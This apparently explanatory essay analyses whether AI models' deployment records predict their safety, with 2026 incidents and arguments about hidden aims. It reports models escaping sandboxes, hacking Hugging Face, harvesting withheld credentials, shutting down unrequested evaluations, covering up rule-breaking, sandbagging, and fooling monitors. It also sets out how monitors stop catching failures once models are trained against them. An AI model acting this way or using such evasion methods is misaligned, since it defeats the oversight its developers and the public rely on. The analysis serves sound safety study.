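OpenAI stopped using the model internally and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews everything the model has done in a session and can pause the work until a person has looked at it. When the company replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. By July 20, after several weeks of renewed use, it had seen no serious attempt to get around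 the safeguards.

That is a short record, since the several weeks might cover only a few thousand long tasks. If there were 3,000 and none had a serious failure, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in 1,000. The additional training also changed the weights, so the record from before the pause describes a different model.

Far fewer people were exposed than in the GPT-4o case, and the damage seems to have been slight. But even limited internal use had an effect outside the company that OpenAI couldn't reverse. The model had posted its work to a public contest to train small language models quickly. OpenAI soon withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries credited it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model. The contest benefited from the leak, but OpenAI couldn't have recalled something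 dangerous either.

The case partly supports the assumption that failures appear while they are still mild. The company found the problem during the smallest stage, when it could still stop. It was also lucky that the model in the security case had explained, in its reasoning and to the user, that it was trying to get around the check. A model that kept quiet about this would have been harder to catch.

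### Releases held back in 2026

During 2026, developers and governments began adding longer stages between internal use and general release. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". An executive order that month had called for voluntary government review of powerful models. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) explains that the government could have access for up to 30 days before a broader release to trusted partners.

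OpenAI accepted the limited preview and expected it to last a few weeks, but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The company argued that the process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

Google made a similar choice with Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. At first, the only users outside Google were members of a program for vetted cybersecurity defenders, which had more than 650 member organizations (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Google planned to offer it next to paying API customers and subscribers to its most expensive plan, but gave no date for general release (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*).

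Stages like these protect the public and give defenders a head start, but they are less useful for predicting how a model will behave once everyone has it. Google gave the defenders and its own staff a version without the usual restrictions on hacking tasks, so they used a different serving system from the public's and sent it different traffic. Choosing trusted partners also keeps most attackers out, so a preview without incidents is poor evidence of how well a model will withstand attack. Partners can help by attacking the model deliberately.

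Anthropic held back models several times. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse. Anthropic had separately limited employees' use of one model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

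Johnson's article also presents the six weeks as a delay to a release. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) report that Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

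Delaying training is more cautious than delaying release, because a company that holds back a finished model still has to secure its weights and control how its own staff use it.

### Risks before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by METR in January 2025, gives reasons for such caution. It argues that testing before release makes sense for products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys, but that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or the model might pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

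Testing just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. METR also points out that training is harder to reverse than use. A company can switch a model off in minutes, but someone might steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

Events in 2026 supported METR's argument. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) describes how models being tested for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The harm therefore occurred before the first stage of any rollout. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training and hacking tests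 after disclosing three incidents of its own in July.

Internal use can also be extensive. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the defenders got it. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic staff used heavily for programming and generating data, but that the company had no plans to release. The public record of Anthropic's released models, however good, contained no evidence about this one.

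Developers have responded by moving some of their checks earlier. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, for its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) goes further and argues that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

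OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes the company's controls, with separate sections on research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and can stop the output of a model used in research within 35 seconds of an order. Restoring the old GPT-4o had taken about 24 hours. The shorter time greatly reduces T in the formula for total failures, though it is counted only from when someone or something notices the problem.

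After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to improve future ones. Two weeks is enough time for some tests, but too short to reveal a problem that takes months to appear.

Outsiders have also begun to see how companies use their models internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four groups, including METR and Apollo Research, that will evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Johnson reports a similar arrangement at Anthropic. These arrangements partly address METR's complaint that companies impose risks in secret, but the public still has to rely on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

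### Does correction work?

OpenAI sees this history as support for its policy. The company says that no fixed set of tests can catch every problem, and that small-scale use revealed problems its tests had missed. It corrected the GPT-4o update within days and the long-running model before any release. It added new tests after both failures, so the next model was tested more rigorously.

A critic could argue from the same facts that the tests keep failing. OpenAI checked GPT-4o in four ways and still released a faulty version to hundreds of millions of people. Its tests of the long-running model missed a different kind of failure, and the controls meant to contain its hacking tests also failed. Each time, the company added a safeguard against what had just gone wrong. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that learning by deployment is most dangerous when something discontinuous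 happens, because experience is least likely to help a developer anticipate it.

Both readings fit the evidence because they concern different questions. The record shows that developers can correct failures that people notice and that do limited damage at first, and that tests before deployment are unreliable at finding new kinds of failure. It can't show what share of all failures developers catch, because it omits failures nobody has noticed. In the formula for total failures, k is at least one because an alarm that responds to failures can't go off before the first one, which is acceptable if that failure is flattery but not if it is a catastrophe.

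The harm a model can do before it is corrected also depends on how the developer deploys it. Mowshowitz distinguishes closed deployment, in which the developer keeps the weights and can switch the model off, from open deployment, in which the developer publishes them and can't. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, many people demanded that it publish the full weights at once. Mowshowitz points out that nobody knew then that the fears about GPT-2 would look silly now, and that a developer should test a guess that a model is harmless while it can still reverse the release.

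The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence so far that developers will sometimes use deployment to decide when to stop, as Mowshowitz thinks they must. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early signs of Astra's hacking ability as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards and adjust the pace of development. But the companies mostly decided for themselves when to pause and resume. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of experts recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

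Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei wants the law to require some of these decisions.

### Larger steps later

Holding models back from the public could undermine the case for small steps. AI Futures Notes warns that if a company delays public release but keeps developing and using stronger models internally, the gap between what it has and what the public has seen will grow. Fewer outsiders would be able to study what is coming, and they would have less time to understand it. Meanwhile, the company could be using a model with hidden bad aims to build the next one. By the time the public got a model capable of doing great harm, it might be too late to intervene.

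Skipping models, as Anthropic planned to do with Model 2, makes each public release a bigger improvement on the last. A steady delay leaves the public further behind without making the improvements bigger. Suppose a company finishes a better model every two months. If it releases each one four months late, the public is four months behind, but each release still brings two months of progress. If it releases only every third model, each release brings six months of progress. A temporary hold can have both effects if the company goes straight to a newer model when the hold ends.

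Either way, the public record becomes less relevant to the company's strongest model. Giving that model to selected partners helps somewhat, but AI Futures Notes argues it misses most of the benefits of full release, including wide public awareness of what AI can do.

AI Futures Notes presents several good arguments against prompt public release. Release gives criminals as well as defenders access to the model. It can also speed up rival developers, who can use the model in their own research or train their models on its output. Keeping public models well behind internal ones might even be the best protection against misuse for a while, because defenders would have a long head start. But a company would have to stay disciplined for years and give up a lot of revenue.

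The essay tentatively recommends that companies delay public release only if they also slow development and internal use. For models able to automate AI research, it favors public release before the company uses them for its own research. OpenAI and Google did the opposite with GPT-5.6 and Argon, at least for a time, by giving access to their own staff but not the public. Anthropic's training delay is closer to the recommendation because it also slows the internal model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

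## Capability jumps

A record of good behavior covers only what models could do at the time. If an assistant can't find security flaws in a web browser, its log will contain no attacks that exploit them, however it might behave if it could find them. People who object to trusting a model on its record for this reason may mean any of three things.

People who warn about capability jumps may mean that new abilities create kinds of failure that could not occur before, so there is no past rate for them. They may also mean that the same failure rate does more harm when a model is more capable or has more permissions. Or they may mean that a model could behave well only because misbehaving would not benefit it, and could stop behaving well once it would, even though its weights had not changed.

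### Failures with no earlier rate

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, is a well-documented example of a capability jump. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" over the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With little human help, Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write programs to exploit them. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

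Opus 4.6 exploited a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably, though in a test that left out some of Firefox's defenses. Logs of Opus 4.6 would therefore have contained almost no working Firefox exploits, mainly because the model could rarely produce one. No one could have used those logs to predict how many Mythos Preview would produce for the same users.

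Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. It gave access to organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. The company says its formal safety policy didn't require these limits. It based the decision on what the model could do, because there was no record of public use.

New abilities can also bring out misbehavior by the model itself. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model reached the internet and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. A weaker model with the same tendency would have failed to escape, so nobody could have learned from its log what it would do afterward.

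Anthropic had looked for such problems before its staff began using the model. For 24 hours it restricted access to a small group, which ran about a dozen sets of tests and found no sign of consistent hidden goals. The most worrying behavior appeared only later, in monitored use by employees. Anthropic says the early tests missed it because its automated tester imitates very long sessions poorly, the worst behavior was rare, and a small group couldn't reproduce the variety of real work.

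Employees and monitoring software eventually found a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions, and Anthropic changed the training in response. This supports premise 3, since monitoring found failures that tests had missed, but only after they had happened on the company's own systems.

### Safer on average but riskier

Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model on nearly every measure, but says it probably poses a greater alignment-related risk than any earlier one. The company compares it to a skilled mountain guide who, though careful, may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner would, because people hire skilled guides for harder climbs.

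The model's average behavior improved. In tests, it showed less than half as much deception-related behavior as Opus 4.6. Monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clear cover-ups in fewer than 1 in a million coding sessions.

But the rare failures could do more damage. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations that anyone was running, despite warnings to be careful. In several cases, early versions searched the memory of running programs and found passwords or access keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

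The expected loss is the number of tasks multiplied by the failure rate and the average cost of a failure. Suppose a company replaces a model with a more reliable one, gives it more work and lets it change live systems without review:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Failures per month | 10 | 10 |
| Average cost of a failure | $500 | $20,000 |
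| Expected monthly loss | $5,000 | $200,000 |

The failure rate has fallen to a fifth of what it was, but the expected loss is 40 times as high, so a developer that published only the failure rate would report an improvement.

### How trust widens use

The new model in the table got more work and more access because the company trusted it. Anthropic's staff similarly found Mythos Preview unusually reliable, so they used it more broadly, often with more permissions and less frequent human involvement than with earlier models.

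A model's good record feeds back into how people use it. When a model does well on short, supervised tasks, people let it handle longer ones alone, relying on a record that came from the short tasks. The good record itself therefore changes q, the mix of inputs in the failure formula, without any outside event such as a new law.

Trust can also damage the record that people use to judge the model. Suppose reviewers notice 90% of failures when they check every task. If the company then has them check only one task in ten, they will notice 9% of all failures. Recorded failures per task will fall tenfold even if the model behaves as before. If managers take this as an improvement and cut supervision again, the record will look better still.

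Anthropic recognizes part of this problem. It says the main remaining risk of hidden, situation-dependent misbehavior comes from changes in how its staff use the model, such as heavy use of new software around it that brings out behavior nobody has seen. It also urged its outside partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

A company can still reasonably give a reliable model more work. It can treat each new permission as a new stage in a rollout, with its own monitoring and failure count. This takes discipline, because people want to stop checking a model once it rarely makes mistakes.

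### The first critical try

So far the model's good behavior has been real but incomplete. The objection is most serious when a model's good behavior depends on whether it could get away with behaving worse.

Suppose a model has an aim its developer didn't intend. It would gain G if it misbehaved successfully and lose C if someone caught it, and it judges its chance of success to be s. Misbehaving pays if

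sG > (1 − s)C, or s > C/(G + C)

If a model would lose nine times as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding, misbehaving is worthwhile only when s is above 90%. With s at 50%, the model could behave perfectly in a billion conversations. If its operator then removed a monitor or granted it new access, and s rose to 95%, the same frozen model would misbehave. Freezing fixed f for every input, including those that offer a good opportunity to misbehave, but no such inputs had appeared in the model's earlier traffic.

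The best-known source for the catastrophic form of this argument is MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, first posted in 2022. Yudkowsky argues that people must align a dangerously capable AI on the "first critical try", because failure would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out part of the reasoning more formally in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Combining the two gives roughly this:

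1. At some point, developers will build an AI that could kill or disempower everyone if it tried.
2. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AI chooses to do, because they can no longer rely on its inability to succeed.
3. Nobody can safely test that choice in advance. All the earlier evidence comes from situations in which the AI could not have succeeded.
4. An AI that would take over if it could has a reason to behave well until it can, so its record may look just like that of a trustworthy AI.
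5. So a good record from before that point doesn't show that the AI will behave well after it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* together, illustrate the third and fourth premises in an online supplement. In their example, people test whether a co-worker called Bob would make a good dictator by making him the pretend dictator of a town. Bob might behave well only because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job. A reader quotes the passage in the comments on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a critical essay by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI.

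The argument shows only that a good record might fail to reveal a hidden aim, not that any model has one. Carlsmith also points out that sipping from a new bottle of water is a "critical try" in the same sense, since the drinker can't learn from swallowing a deadly poison. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. The first moon landing succeeded because engineers had learned enough from safer work that was similar in the ways that mattered.

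The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Evidence from inputs that are safe to test has to predict behavior on inputs that are dangerous to test. Carlsmith notes that people make this kind of prediction about each other. Someone can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them given the chance, even if the friend has never had it.

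The argument is much weaker when the stakes are lower. If an agent starts stealing as soon as it gets control of a company's payments, the company will lose money, but it can investigate and warn others. The third premise applies fully only when nobody could recover from the failure.

### What a clean record is worth

A clean record is weaker evidence against a hidden aim when the model is better able to hide one. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim and is behaving well to avoid getting caught. If such a model would visibly slip up once in a million tasks, 3 million clean tasks should cut the assessor's estimate to about half a percent. If it would slip up once in a billion, the same record would leave the estimate at almost 10%. If it would never slip up, no number of clean tasks would change the estimate.

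Anthropic reasons similarly about its own models. It believes that Opus 4.6 and earlier models weren't capable enough to hide a consistent bad aim through so much use, so the absence of warning signs counts in their favor. It also takes this as evidence that its training methods don't tend to produce models with such aims. But Anthropic gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the gap in ability between it and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between earlier releases. The company concedes that, in principle, a model could decide it must not get caught and do nothing noticeable for many months. Good behavior in important work then wouldn't be enough to show that the model was safe.

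Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could hide something by giving it a secret side task to complete without alerting a monitor. When its written reasoning was long, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. In another test, every recent model eventually revealed a secret password during a long conversation. Anthropic is therefore moderately confident that Mythos Preview couldn't have kept a hidden aim secret throughout its testing and early use.

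These results make the clean record more informative, but the model could probably tell that the side tasks were tests, and Anthropic can't rule out that it performed badly on purpose. In a separate test of research ability, it picked a lower-scoring answer so that it would look less suspicious. This kind of evidence also gets weaker as models improve, since trusting a model that could keep a secret for a year would require a different argument.

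Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that aren't in the log. When early versions of Mythos Preview covered up rule-breaking, Anthropic found active internal patterns associated with concealment and manipulation, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. But someone had already noticed these cases.

### Smooth progress and sudden results

One reply to all three versions of the objection is that abilities don't jump. Barak argues that AI has improved continuously, though exponentially, and that different skills pass human level at different times. On this view, no single moment separates safe models from dangerous ones, lessons from today's models carry over to slightly better ones, and people who use AI also become better able to defend themselves.

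Results on particular tasks can change suddenly, as they did when Mythos Preview began to exploit Firefox flaws reliably. But a sudden change in results can come from gradual improvement. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets 95% of steps right will complete the task 0.6% of the time, while one that gets 99.7% right will complete it 74% of the time. The completion rate jumps even though accuracy per step rises by only 4.7 percentage points.

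Anthropic tracks progress with an index that combines hundreds of tests into one score. The index rose fairly steadily across earlier models, then faster with Mythos Preview. Recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. The estimate is rough, partly because few of the tests were hard enough to measure the new model well. Anthropic attributes the faster progress to advances by human researchers and doesn't know whether it will continue.

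Smooth progress in capability helps a developer anticipate failures only if the developer tracks a measure that shows it. The failures in a deployment record are mostly completed actions, such as a working attack or a deleted database, so they can go from almost none to many between one model and the next. A developer that also recorded how far each incomplete attempt got might anticipate the increase.

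### Small steps and near misses

Critics say the most serious version of the objection still applies even if progress is smooth. One commenter on Barak's essay describes the important gap as between failures that people can learn from and failures that kill the observer. That gap still has to be crossed, even if progress toward it is slow.

Another commenter replies that the two sides of the gap may still be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This seems right but incomplete. Small steps in capability do reduce how much else changes at the same time. If a new model is only slightly more capable and does the same work with the same tools, most of the old evidence about invented facts or careless edits should still apply. But a new opportunity can arise suddenly, for example when somebody gives the model an administrator's password.

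The better reason for optimism is that a badly aligned model's misalignment would probably show early. Barak expects accidents and other harm from AI well before any model could cause a global catastrophe. A commenter who supports the essay adds that a model with a hidden aim would have to conceal it every time, while still making mistakes at everything else.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when it thinks its odds of success are above 90%. It has a million opportunities, each with a true success rate of 50%, but it overestimates its odds badly enough to act on one in every 10,000. It will then try 100 times and fail about 50 times, which should produce plenty of evidence of its misbehavior.

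A model might also act early because it expected its developer to replace it, so it would lose little by getting caught. If C were only a ninth of G, misbehaving would be worthwhile for the model at any chance of success above 10%, and most attempts with chances that low would fail. But a model that cared only whether some AI eventually succeeded, and expected its successors to share its aims, could wait for them.

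The warnings could also stop too soon. Suppose models learn to hide their aims reliably at one level of ability but could take over only at a much higher one. Researchers would catch and learn from models below the first level, but see nothing suspicious between the two. A commenter who describes this case adds that the models people catch may differ in important ways from those they miss.

The incidents with Mythos Preview were warnings of a sort. Anthropic noticed them while the damage was limited, as Barak's argument predicts. The company is fairly confident that the model had no hidden goal and was trying to complete the tasks people had given it, but by means they wouldn't have accepted. These cases are therefore better evidence of how well monitoring catches recklessness than of how well it would catch a model that deceives patiently.

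### Widening permissions slowly

A company can also limit what a model could gain by misbehaving. Suppose it wants to keep the expected loss below $1 per task. After n tasks without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, so the company can risk up to n/3 dollars on each task. That limit is about $333 after 1,000 tasks and $333,000 after a million.

This works well if the failure rate doesn't depend on the amount at stake. A model that invents an invoice number once in 10,000 tasks will probably do so about as often on large invoices as on small ones. But a model that would steal only when it could get at least $100,000 would have a perfect record until the company, relying on that record, raised the limit that far.

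A firm upper limit would avoid this but make the models somewhat less useful. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever in a position to take over the world, which would make the first premise of the argument false for any one system. He is less hopeful about groups of AIs, which might cooperate, or might each seize some power at about the same time without any agreement. Frozen weights make the second possibility more worrying, because all the copies of a model can react to the same news even if they can't communicate.

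### When misbehavior disappears from the record

Developers monitor models for misbehavior and train it away, which makes a clean record harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times in a million tasks and its developer's monitor catches 90 of those cases. The developer then trains the model until it no longer misbehaves in any way the monitor can catch. The next version still misbehaves 10 times in a million tasks, but the monitor catches none of those cases.

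The improvement is real, but the record exaggerates it. By the rule of three, a million tasks with no detected failures suggest a failure rate below 3 in a million, but the true rate is 10 in a million. The monitor used to catch 90% of failures and now catches none, because the only failures left after training are ones it can't detect.

The training might also teach the model to hide some of what it used to do openly. Yudkowsky warns in *AGI Ruin* that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. If 40 of the 90 cases became hidden instead of disappearing, the true rate would be 50 in a million, but the recorded rate would still be zero. METR similarly warns that a sharp fall in observed misbehavior could be a bad sign.

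Anthropic tested how well one of its training monitors catches disguised cheating. It had Mythos Preview rewrite examples of cheating to make them less suspicious. After a single rewrite, the monitor still flagged every kind of cheating often enough for Anthropic to treat that kind as a severe problem. When Mythos Preview was allowed up to 50 edits and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the kinds fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

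The company took other precautions when it responded to the incidents with early versions. It added training exercises that penalized behavior such as gaining unauthorized access. The exercises didn't copy the situations where the incidents had occurred, so if the model then behaved better in those situations, it had presumably learned something more general than how to pass the exercises. They also gave no reward for finishing a task, so the model couldn't score higher by breaking the rules more discreetly.

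These precautions make it more likely that the improvement was real, but they didn't all work as planned. In about 8% of training episodes, a technical error let the software that assigned rewards read the model's private reasoning, and Anthropic doesn't know how much this affected that reasoning.

A frozen model doesn't learn to avoid its monitor, so training can't explain a fall in recorded failures between updates. A new version may have learned to, so when the fall comes with an update, the developer needs at least one monitor whose findings have played no part in training. Anthropic's monitors don't fully meet this standard. The company doesn't train its models directly against them, but it uses their findings to decide what to fix, so the findings still influence training.
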